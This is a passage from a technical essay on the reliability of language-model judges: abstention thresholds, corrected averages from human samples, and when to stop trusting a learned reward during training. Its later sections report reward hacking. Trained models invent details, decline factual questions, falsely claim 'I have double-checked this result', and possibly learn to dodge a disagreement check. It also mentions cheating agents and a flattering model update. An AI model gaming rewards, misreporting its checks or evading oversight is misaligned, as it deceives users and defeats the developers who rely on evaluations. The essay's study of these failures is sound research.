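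The researchers' alternative is to simulate annotators. They prompt the judge several times on the same pair, each time showing it a few choices that one human annotator made on other pairs and asking it to predict that annotator's choice on this one. The average of the predicted probabilities is the confidence. If the judge predicts that five simulated annotators would choose answer A with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.7, the verdict is A and the confidence is 0.75. On AlpacaEval, this method cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error to 0.095 and raised its AUROC to 0.72. Mistral-7B's calibration error fell from 0.374 to 0.075.

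It isn't clear that simulating annotators causes the improvement. The researchers tested this by keeping the examples but replacing the annotators' choices with random ones. GPT-4-turbo's calibration error on AlpacaEval was still only 0.113, and its AUROC was 0.705. Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval therefore seems to come from averaging over varied prompts, not from imitating particular people. The real choices mattered more for summaries, where they lowered the error from 0.079 to 0.039.

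The method is also expensive. In the chatbot experiment, using five simulated annotators instead of one raised coverage from 60.9% to 63.2% but more than quadrupled the cost of the model calls.

Researchers have tried many other measures of confidence. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) lists consistency across repeated samples, disagreement within a committee of different judges, and separate models trained to predict when a judge is wrong. For judges that give grades, conformal prediction replaces the single grade with a set that contains the human grade at a chosen rate. These sets can be too wide to help. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B graded the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and at a 10% error level the average set contained three of the five grades.

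### Asking in both orders

Some false confidence comes from the order of the answers, because judges tend to favour a particular position. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, put each pair to the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and average the two probabilities that answer A is better. They then turn the average, p̄, into an uncertainty score, its entropy:

$$s = -\left[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\right]$$

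The score is 0 when p̄ is 0 or 1 and has a maximum of 0.69 when p̄ is 0.5. Suppose the judge prefers A with probability 0.95 when A comes first and 0.35 when it comes second. The first order alone would give a score of 0.20, which would look confident. Averaging the two orders gives p̄ = 0.65 and a score that is also 0.65. This is close to the maximum, so the judge will probably abstain.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, this score had an AUROC of 0.685 on the MT-Bench benchmark, compared with 0.594 for simulated annotators, and it needed only two model calls per pair. Badshah and colleagues compared the two methods only on their two smallest judges. Stated confidence did no better than chance for all four judges they tested, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50. But the new score requires access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

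SCOPE also controls errors differently. It accepts a threshold if the number of disagreements satisfies

$$w \le \alpha n - 1$$

With 260 accepted pairs and a 10% limit, SCOPE allows up to 25 disagreements, so it would accept the 22 in 260 that the exact bound rejected. It would also keep the loosest threshold that satisfies the inequality, even if a stricter one fails. It can be more lenient because its stated guarantee is only that the error rate is within the limit on average over many possible calibration sets, not for the particular set a developer has.

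The proof of that guarantee wrongly treats the new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases after the calibration cases alone have determined the threshold. Suppose a judge is right half the time and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. In about one calibration set in a thousand, its ten most confident verdicts are all correct, and a threshold passes because 0 ≤ 0.1 × 10 − 1. Whenever SCOPE accepts new verdicts from this judge, 50% of them are wrong, rather than 10%.

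In practice this seems to matter little when the score is informative and the calibration set is large. Badshah and colleagues used 1,000 calibration pairs from each of three benchmarks. At a 10% limit, the average error was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and benchmark. Coverage varied much more, from 24.6% for the smallest judge on MT-Bench to 98.3% for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench.

Stricter limits leave very few pairs for the judge to decide. At a 5% limit on MT-Bench, the smallest judge accepted 1.8% of pairs and the largest, Llama-3.1-70B, accepted 7.2%. A developer who used that limit and sent the rest to people would pay for human judgement on almost every pair.

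### Searching before abstaining

Sometimes a judge is uncertain only because it lacks a fact. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) add a web search before the judge abstains. Their judges mark a single factual answer as right or wrong. If the judge is confident enough from memory, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the judge's prompt and applies another threshold to the new verdict. The judge abstains only if that verdict also fails its threshold.

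At a 20% error limit, the search raised a Qwen3-8B judge's coverage on the Natural Questions benchmark from 7% to 82%. Much of this gain came from better judging. The judge was right on 79% of all the questions with search results, against 54% from memory, so it had to turn away relatively few to get its errors below 20%. The search made judges less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, which the second threshold is meant to catch. A 20% limit is also loose, and at 5% the same judge accepted essentially nothing on this benchmark.

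Measured errors stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and benchmark. The formal guarantee is weaker than this suggests, because it applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the researchers searched many pairs and kept the one with the highest coverage. They also report a conservative version that corrects for the search. In the main results, a language model labelled each answer by comparing it with stored reference answers, so the error rates measure disagreement with that model's labels.

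The paper describes abstained cases as going to human review, but according to a footnote, the researchers excluded those cases and didn't implement any review. The search is still useful to a developer who does want human review, because it reduces the share of cases that people must be paid to judge.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All of these guarantees rest on exchangeability, the assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. A change in the mix of prompts can break it. Suppose that at the threshold of 0.90 the judge disagrees with people on 5% of accepted pairs about everyday topics and 25% of accepted pairs about tax. If tax makes up 10% of the accepted calibration pairs, the overall rate is 7%. If tax makes up half of the accepted pairs in the next batch, the rate rises to 15%, even though the judge, its level of confidence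 and the threshold are unchanged.

A judge's error rate can rise when it grades a new model, even if the prompts stay the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves, so some judges substantially overrated models from their own provider. If a developer calibrates a judge on one company's models and then uses it on a model closely related to the judge, the original error estimate will probably be too low. The paper recommends checking every combination of model and judge against ground truth.

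Confidence thresholds are hardest to apply when a model is trained against the judge. *Range-GRPO* (2026), which uses calibrated judge scores in reinforcement learning, points out that updates to the model can move its answers away from the calibration data. Training also steers answers towards the judge's errors, so the judge's confident mistakes can become a growing share of the accepted verdicts. A calibration set collected before training can't reveal this change.

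A threshold can remain reliable after some changes. Jung and colleagues divided their chatbot data so that no model in the test set appeared in the calibration set. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs at every level they tried, although coverage at the 85% target fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. This is good evidence that a threshold can still work for a new model similar to those used in calibration. But the models all came from the same collection of public conversations, and the test involved no training against the judge. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later and got largely different pages, but errors stayed within the limit. They still advise recalibrating after any change to the task, the judge or the model being judged.

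Collecting a new calibration set for every change is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse the old one, such as reweighting it. In the tax example, tax pairs make up 10% of the old accepted pairs and 50% of the new ones, so each old tax pair should count five times. Everyday pairs fall from 90% to 50%, so each of those should count about 0.56 times. The weighted disagreement rate is then 15%, which is correct for the new batch, and the developer can see that the threshold is too lax without buying new labels. The estimate is less precise, however, because with these weights 200 accepted pairs carry about as much information as 72 pairs from the new mix would.

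Weights that are easy to calculate for two topics are hard to calculate for whole texts, because texts differ in countless ways unrelated to the judge's errors. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (ICML 2026) proposes a method called RoWCI, which reduces each input to a small structured description of what explains the judge's errors and calculates the weights from that description. In tests on new models, changed ways of responding and new topics, its error intervals for judge scores stayed closer to their stated reliability than those of other calibration methods. *Range-GRPO* applies the same technique during training.

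Reweighting is useful when topics shift, but it only partly addresses a model that has learned to exploit the judge. It works if the judge errs at the same rate as before on inputs with the same description. If training produces answers whose descriptions resemble those of earlier answers but which fool the judge more often, the weights stay about the same and the estimate is wrong. Afrin and Shihab's impossibility result applies too, so the developer still needs at least a few labels on the new answers. RoWCI produces intervals around scores, so the developer would have to add a rule for using them to accept or defer cases.

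### Confident errors that all judges share

Even when exchangeability holds, the accepted verdicts contain errors. The developer's judge disagreed with people on 6% of accepted calibration pairs. At that rate, people would reverse about 228 of the 3,800 verdicts accepted later. The rule sends none of these to a rater, because they all have a confidence of at least 0.90.

A cascade has the same weakness because it consults a stronger judge only when the cheaper one is uncertain, so the cheaper judge's confident mistakes stand. Consulting the stronger judge even when the cheaper one is confident might not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort, and combining the two in a cascade gained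 little. The paper suggests several possible causes, including overly literal reading, shared training and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't separate them.

Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal errors that they all share. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) gave 32 judges three sets of questions about how sentences relate, such as whether one follows from another. In the hardest set, the average judge matched the human label 66% of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, the chance of all 32 being wrong on a given item would be around one in a quadrillion. All 32 contradicted the human label on 38 items in that set, and on 8 and 4 items in the others. The models may share a flaw, or some items may just be very hard. Either way, a fallback rule based on disagreement would treat those 50 items as the safest.

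Using judges from different providers doesn't seem to prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same one. In a small exploratory comparison on graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found 12 questions on which GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option. Average confidence on these was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. At least one question in the study may have had a faulty answer key, so a person reviewing these cases might have found some mistakes in the test rather than in the models.

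No threshold fixes this, because raising the threshold sends more uncertain cases to people but still leaves the most confident errors unreviewed. In the developer's project, the only confident errors anyone has seen are the 12 disagreements among the accepted calibration pairs. People saw them only because the developer drew the 500 calibration pairs without regard to confidence.

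## Correcting a signal with a human sample instead of replacing it

The developer drew the 500 calibration pairs at random, so they can also use the human labels on those pairs to estimate how far off the judge's average is. If they only want the new model's win rate, they can keep the judge's verdict on every pair, calculate the win rate from those verdicts, and correct it by the average error in the labelled sample.

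### The corrected average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out this correction for many kinds of statistic. For a simple average it is the same as an older method from survey sampling, the difference estimator. Let Y be 1 if people prefer the new model's answer and 0 if they prefer the old one's, and let f be the judge's verdict on the same scale. With n labelled pairs and N unlabelled ones, the corrected win rate is

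$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j) - Y_j\big)$$

The first term is the win rate on the unlabelled pairs according to the judge, and the second is the judge's average error on the labelled pairs. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that both sets of pairs come from the same distribution and the developer hasn't tuned the judge on the labelled pairs.

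Suppose people would prefer the new model's answer in 60% of all pairs, and the judge is wrong on 15% of pairs, whichever model's answer is better. The judge counts 15% of the new model's wins as losses, which lowers the measured win rate by 9 points, and 15% of its losses as wins, which raises it by 6 points. The judge therefore reports a win rate of 57%.

In a typical sample of 500 pairs, people prefer the new answer in 300. The judge misses 45 of those wins and adds 30 false ones, so it counts 285. Its average error is −15/500, or −3 percentage points, and subtracting that error from the judge's 57% win rate gives 60%.

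The variance of the corrected estimate has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}$$

Here σ²_{f−Y} measures how much the judge's error varies from pair to pair, and σ²_f measures how much its verdicts vary. A grader that gave every answer exactly one point too many would have σ²_{f−Y} = 0, and a single human label would be enough to correct it. The developer's judge is right on most pairs and wrong by a whole win on the others, so its error varies a lot:

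$$\frac{0.149}{500} + \frac{0.245}{9500} \approx 0.000298 + 0.000026 = 0.000324$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of this variance, or about 3.5 points. The 500 human labels alone would give a variance of 0.24/500 and a margin of 4.3 points. Getting the margin down to 3.5 points without the judge would take about 740 human labels, so the 9,500 judge verdicts reduce it about as much as 240 more human labels would.

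Collecting more judge verdicts would barely help, because over nine-tenths of the variance comes from the first part, which only human labels can reduce. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the margin would be 3.4 points.

### Weighting the judge's contribution

The plain correction can do harm. If the judge were wrong on 30% of pairs, the corrected margin would be 4.9 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

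$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

Ȳ is the human win rate on the labelled pairs, and the two other averages are the judge's win rates on the unlabelled and labelled pairs. If the judge's win rate is 57% on the unlabelled pairs but 54% on the labelled ones, the labelled sample probably happened to be unfavourable to the new model, and the estimate should go up. The weight sets how far the estimate moves. A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge.

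The developer can estimate the best weight from the labelled sample. With large samples, the result is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone. In the running example, the best weight is about 0.65, which cuts the margin to 3.2 points, about what 920 human labels would give without the judge, using only 500. With the judge that is wrong on 30% of pairs, the best weight falls to 0.37, and the margin is 4.0 points instead of 4.9.

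The same formulas show how many human labels a developer needs for a given margin. The table assumes a true win rate of 60%, 10,000 pairs in total and the best weight.

| 95% margin | Human labels alone | With a judge wrong on 15% of pairs | With a judge wrong on 5% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±4 points | 580 | 310 | 120 |
| ±3 points | 1,020 | 560 | 220 |
| ±2 points | 2,300 | 1,350 | 560 |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many labels, with or without a judge. The figure of 120 is optimistic, because a sample that small would contain only about six judge errors, too few to estimate their average reliably.

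### Why the saving is limited

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. With unlimited judge verdicts, each human label is worth

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels used alone. In the running example ρ² is 0.48 and τ is 1.9. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that for yes-or-no scores no unbiased method can do better than the weighted correction, as long as it treats the judge as a black box. They then ask how large ρ² can be when the judge is no better than the model under test.

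Let b be the share of the model's outputs that deserve a pass. If the share of the judge's verdicts that are right is at least one half but no more than b, then ρ² is at most one half. The correction then can't cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many judge verdicts the developer collects.

For example, suppose the new model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge correctly grades 90% of the model's answers. In the best case for the developer, the judge catches every wrong answer, so all its mistakes are false alarms. It then flags 20% of the answers, half of which are actually wrong.

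An unflagged answer is certainly right, while a flagged one has a 50% chance of being right, which gives it a variance of 0.25. The judge's verdicts therefore reduce the average variance from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. People still have to resolve five-ninths of the original uncertainty, so each human label is worth at most 9/5, or 1.8, labels used without the judge. If the model and the judge were both right 99% of the time, the figure would be 1.98, and it approaches 2 but never exceeds it as their accuracy rises further.

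The judge's mistakes are at least as common as the failures the developer is trying to count, so a flag is at best as likely to be a real failure as a false alarm. Better judges don't remove the problem if the models under test also improve.

The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, each human label is worth at most 2/ε labels used without the judge. A judge with a quarter of the model's error rate could in principle make each label worth eight. This might happen where developers have enough data to train a specialised evaluator, or where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

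The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to the developer's comparison, because the judge is right on 85% of pairs and the new model wins only 60%. The looser limit is about 5.3, but the actual factor is only 1.9, so the developer should calculate ρ² from the labelled pairs instead of relying on either limit.

That calculation is still needed when the agreement rate is high. If a model's answers are safe 95% of the time, a judge that marks every answer safe agrees with people 95% of the time but does not reduce the number of human labels needed.

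### Savings in practice

Dorner and colleagues measured the largest possible saving in human labels on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B as judges. Each human label combined with the judge's labels was worth less than two human labels used alone, often substantially less, except when flagship models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, some results came close to two, but none reached it.

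Replacing the judge's yes or no with a probability helped somewhat. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, the factor rose slightly above two for a model about five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was stronger than the judge. Dividing MMLU into its 57 subjects made little difference. When Claude judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in only six of them.

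Earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues review found similar or smaller savings. A 2018 study that used the automatic text metrics of the time found a gain of about 10%. With language-model judges, gains in effective sample size were rarely above 50% and never reached 100%. All the measurements used models that are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

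The theorem covers only unbiased methods, so a developer might do better by accepting a little bias. Shen and colleagues take this approach. They estimate the model's failure rate together with the share of real failures the judge catches and the share of good answers it wrongly flags. They limit the judge's two rates to ranges calculated from the human labels.

For example, if people find ten failures in the labelled sample and the judge caught eight of them, the method's default range for the catch rate is about 60% to 88%. This limit prevents the method from using an implausible catch rate just because it fits the judge-only data slightly better. The ranges narrow as the developer adds labels.

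On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Estimating the rates separately at different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few human labels. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 9% reduction is like having 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction is like about 40% more.

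These gains are useful, but if the ranges exclude the judge's true error rates, some bias can remain no matter how many cases the developer adds. The method also uses the same labels to set the ranges and to make the final estimate, which worked in the experiments but isn't covered by the theory.

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, found a smaller benefit. They evaluated systems that search for documents before answering a question. Such a system behaves as intended if it answers correctly when the search succeeds and declines to answer when the search fails. The researchers started with 200 cases labelled by reference to known answers and documents, which stood in for human labels, and added verdicts from GPT-4o-mini.

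| Judge verdicts added | Width of 95% interval | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.094 | 0.0174 |
| 500 | 0.084 | 0.0166 |
| 5,000 | 0.080 | 0.0170 |

If the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the 5,000 verdicts narrowed it about as much as adding 75 human labels would have, and the first 500 verdicts produced most of that narrowing. The average error hardly changed.

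The judge's poor accuracy explains much of the result. It accepted 88% of this system's correct answers, but also 43% of the wrong ones. At those rates, the formula for τ gives only about 1.2 for estimating how often the answers are correct. This result comes from one system on one dataset, and a better judge could help much more.

The choice of what to label also mattered. For estimating how often this system behaved as intended, labelling only whether the search succeeded gave 58% as much information as labelling both the search and the answer. Labelling only the answer gave 41%. If checking a search result costs less than checking an answer, a developer may gain more by asking raters about the search instead than by adding thousands of judge verdicts.

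### When a corrected average is enough

Correction works well when the decision depends on an average, such as a win rate, a benchmark score or the share of unsafe answers. Because people label a random sample, they don't need to be better than the judge on the cases where it is least confident, as they do with fallback. But correction treats their labels as the truth, so any errors and inconsistency in them carry over into the result.

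The judge's average error must also be the same on the labelled and unlabelled cases. Labelling a new random sample of cases for each model ensures this. Reusing an old correction may break this condition, because a judge's errors can change from one model to the next.

Such changes can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right and on some further questions too. Dorner and colleagues prove that using the judge's answers as the answer key reverses these models' true ranking, because a model is marked wrong on every question it gets right and the judge gets wrong. In a more realistic test, they used Llama-3-70B's answers to rank ten leading models on MMLU. Llama-3-70B was right on 79% of the questions, but the resulting ranking was still badly distorted.

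A corrected average doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong. In the running example, the corrected win rate is 60%, but about 1,425 of the judge's 9,500 unlabelled verdicts remain wrong. A developer who wants to filter individual answers still needs a rule for single cases, such as a confidence threshold.

The same problem arises with rewards in training. Adding 3 points to every reward doesn't change which answer scores higher, so it doesn't change what the model learns. The developer would need to know which answers the judge overrates.

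The rate of rare severe failures is hard to estimate from a random sample, even though it is an average. If one answer in 1,000 gives dangerous instructions, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. The developer would then have no evidence from the sample about how often the judge catches such answers, and could say with 95% confidence only that their rate is below about 0.6%. That rate would still allow about 57 dangerous answers among the other 9,500.

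Assumptions about the judge's error rates are risky here as well. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, mistakes in the assumed false-alarm rate cause most of the bias. At a failure rate of 1%, a small mistake in that rate biases the estimate 99 times as much as an equal one in the assumed catch rate.

### Random and targeted samples

Because the judge gets most random pairs right, the developer could find more errors per label by running a second judge and having people label only the pairs on which the two disagree. But those labels can't show how accurate the first judge is overall.

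Suppose the two judges disagree on 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs, and the first judge is wrong on 500 of those. It is also wrong on 1,000 of the 9,000 pairs on which they agree, so its true error rate is 15%. If the developer uses all 500 labels on disagreements, the sample shows an error rate of about 50%. The sample contains no information about the other 9,000 pairs, where two-thirds of the errors are. From these labels alone, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

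*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case where this would matter. AI agents did three kinds of machine-learning task, and two judges decided whether each agent had cheated. The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. They agreed least on tasks where the data contained nothing to learn, and these tasks also had by far the lowest cheating rate, 16.3% compared with 57.1% overall. A sample of disagreements would probably contain too many of these runs, so its cheating rate would be a poor guide to the overall rate.

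Weighting can fix an uneven sample only if every case had some chance of selection. For example, the developer could label 250 random pairs from the disagreements and 250 from the rest. The raw error rate would be about 31%, but weighting the two groups by their true sizes gives the right answer:

$$0.1 \times 50\% + 0.9 \times 11.1\% \approx 15\%$$

The margin on this error rate would be about 3.6 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of 500. Sampling disagreements more heavily makes the estimate slightly less precise here because most of the uncertainty is in the larger group.

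Some ways of choosing a sample beat random selection. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely a judge's grades correlate with human grades. It draws 20 random subsets and has people grade the one on which the judge's correlation with other language models is closest to its correlation with them on the full dataset. This reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with a single random subset, and cut the number of human labels needed by about a third. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues) reports up to 41% better precision than random sampling on one measure of agreement.

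Metric Match selects a subset to represent the whole dataset rather than collecting disagreements. Unlike a random sample, it does not guarantee an unbiased estimate. Its success depends on how well the other models predict the way human grades would vary from subset to subset, and errors that all the models share could make those predictions poor. A random sample is therefore safer for a release decision, even if it costs more.

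Targeted labels are still useful for finding rare failures and learning what to repair in the judge. A developer can collect both targeted and random labels. In the running example, moving 100 of the 500 labels to suspicious cases would widen the margin of error on the win rate only from 3.2 to 3.5 points, as long as the developer leaves those 100 labels out of the correction.

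## When to stop relying on a learned reward during training

Training shifts a language model's answers towards those the reward model scores too highly, so an audit sample from early in a run soon goes out of date.

Suppose a reward model scores 99% of answers sensibly and hugely overrates the other 1%. It looks excellent when tested on random answers. But if a developer samples 100 answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one is overrated. An overrated answer is then kept for most prompts, even though the reward model hasn't changed. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, and can also produce kinds of answer that the starting model almost never gave.

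A reward model's past accuracy doesn't show which of its mistakes training will exploit. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against two reward models that were both right on 79.8% of held-out comparisons. One was built on Qwen and the other on Llama, two families of open models. Models trained against the Qwen-based reward invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97–100% of test questions, up from 83–95%. Models trained against the Llama-based reward left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up instead. Neither reward model could check facts, but the Qwen-based one gave higher scores to confident detail and the Llama-based one to answers that seemed diligent.

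*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations separate a reward model's accuracy on fixed comparisons from the quality of the model trained against it.

### The over-optimisation curves

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised language models against these smaller models, and used the gold model to score the results.

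Best-of-n, one of the optimisation methods, samples n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 was "A sponge". The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, which the small model scored higher (0.90 against 0.23) and the gold model scored lower (−0.34 against 0.48). Scores on single questions are erratic, but the averages followed smooth curves.

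The curves depend on how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting point. The usual measure is KL divergence, the average log of how many times likelier the trained model is than the starting model to give the trained model's answers. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score relative to the start was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

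Here α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Setting the slope to zero gives the turning point, which is d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

With illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20, and returns to zero at about 148. If these scores work like those in the reward-model formula, the peak of 0.90 means people would prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's 71% of the time. At a divergence of 100, they would prefer it only 60% of the time.

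Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the original comparisons, so the reward model learns to score length highly, and training then makes answers longer than is useful. Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall, because if the score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher-scoring answers would still improve quality, though by less than the scores predict.

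The gold model also made none of the mistakes human raters make, so the curves leave out those errors. The researchers caution that the curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating their reward.

### What later work confirms and revises

The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

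The 2022 paper had no clean formula for the effect of more human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$$

The comparisons can identify good answers only among those they contain, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. Once the divergence K reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, they provide no more information to guide optimisation. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons roughly doubles log M, so it justifies only about twice the divergence and, in the idealised formula, about 40% more gain.

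The formula fitted experiments over that range well, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, with a large reward model in place of people, and did not include reinforcement learning updates.

Wang and colleagues found that the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing as it did in the 2022 work, and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Even so, 41% to 66% of the rise in the reward model's score was not matched by a rise in the gold score. They attribute the levelling off to a penalty on KL divergence, which is common in such training. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

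However, average quality can stay flat while the model gets much worse on one kind of question. In one of these set-ups, where both the trained model and its reward model were built on Llama, the share of neutral factual questions answered correctly dropped from 35% to 2%. A developer who relies on the learned reward until average quality falls may therefore stop too late.

### A run with five checkpoints

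Suppose the developer with 500 labels now trains a model and saves five checkpoints. In the invented numbers below, the human win rates follow the curve above, and the reward score rises in proportion to d, as it roughly did in the 2022 experiments.

| Checkpoint | KL divergence | Reward score | Human win rate over the starting model | Pairs that a second reward model ranks differently | Transcripts flagged, of 50 |
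|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 67% | 12% | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.0 | 71% | 13% | 1 |
| 3 | 36 | 3.0 | 70% | 15% | 6 |
| 4 | 64 | 4.0 | 66% | 22% | 17 |
| 5 | 100 | 5.0 | 60% | 24% | 31 |

Reviewers flag a transcript when an answer includes "I have double-checked this result" although the model checked nothing. From checkpoint 2 on, the reward score and human preference diverge. Four triggers might alert the developer.

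| Trigger | Rule | Fires at |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | KL divergence above 30 | Checkpoint 3 |
| Disagreement | Second reward model differs on more than 20% of pairs | Checkpoint 4 |
| Human preference | Checkpoint loses significantly to checkpoint 2 in 100 direct comparisons | Checkpoint 5 |
| Transcript review | More than 5 of 50 transcripts flagged | Checkpoint 3 |

The order in which they fire depends on the invented numbers and thresholds.

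### Distance from the starting model

The developer can track KL divergence throughout the run without human labels, but it measures only how much the answers have changed, not whether they have improved. The limit of 30 works in this example only because the turning point is near 20. If β were 0.15 instead of 0.2, the turning point would be near 106, and the same limit would end the run far too soon.

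Limits on divergence don't carry over between training methods either. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they note that a small, well-targeted change could change behaviour a lot with little divergence. A developer therefore needs a trial run with the same method and a similar reward model before choosing a limit, and has to revisit the limit when the number of comparisons changes.

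### Disagreement among reward models

A second reward model can reveal answers that only the first one overrates. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the Qwen-based reward model initially scored invented details above honest uncertainty, while the Llama-based one did not when scoring the same model's answers. Comparing their scores could have exposed that problem. But it would not have revealed that both overrated answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion. Both scored these answers about the same as answers that didn't follow it, even though the gold score for following it was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower.

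The second model is most useful when it is kept out of the reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied training against several reward models together, but such training can exploit the errors that the models share. When Wang and colleagues used the lower of two reward models' scores as the reward, the trained model beat the starting model in 61.4% of comparisons, compared with 66.6% when they used only one reward model. Both figures average the verdicts of two model judges.

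Using disagreement to decide which answers to check during training may have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues set a disagreement threshold that selected 5% of the starting model's answers. The share over the threshold rose to 8.2% during training, so the trigger responded to the change. But slightly more answers than expected had disagreement scores just below the threshold, a possible sign that the model had learned to avoid the check. The evidence is weak because the difference from a run with random checks was not statistically significant.

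### A falling human win rate

Human comparisons are the most direct of the four triggers because they can catch an error that every reward model shares, but they are noisy. If the developer collects 100 labels at each checkpoint comparing it with the starting model, the drop from 71% to 60% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so even at checkpoint 5 the developer couldn't be confident that quality had fallen.

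Comparing checkpoints directly is more efficient. On the same curve, checkpoint 5 would beat checkpoint 2 only 38% of the time. With 100 labels, the margin of error is about 9.5 points, which is small enough to show that checkpoint 5 is worse. Checkpoint 4 would beat checkpoint 2 45% of the time, which 100 labels can't distinguish from a tie. Repeated testing also increases the chance of a false alarm, so the developer should decide in advance how often to test.

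Near the peak, the delay does little harm, because checkpoints 2 and 3 differ by only about one point. The bigger risk is that the audit sample contains the wrong prompts. If few of the prompts are factual questions, a model that stops answering such questions may still have a steady win rate. Raters can also approve of the behaviour the developer wants to avoid, as users did with the flattering GPT-4o update.

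### Reviewing transcripts for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Reviewers look for it in the answers and, where available, in the model's reasoning and actions. This can reveal how the model gets its reward, even before the win rate shows any harm.

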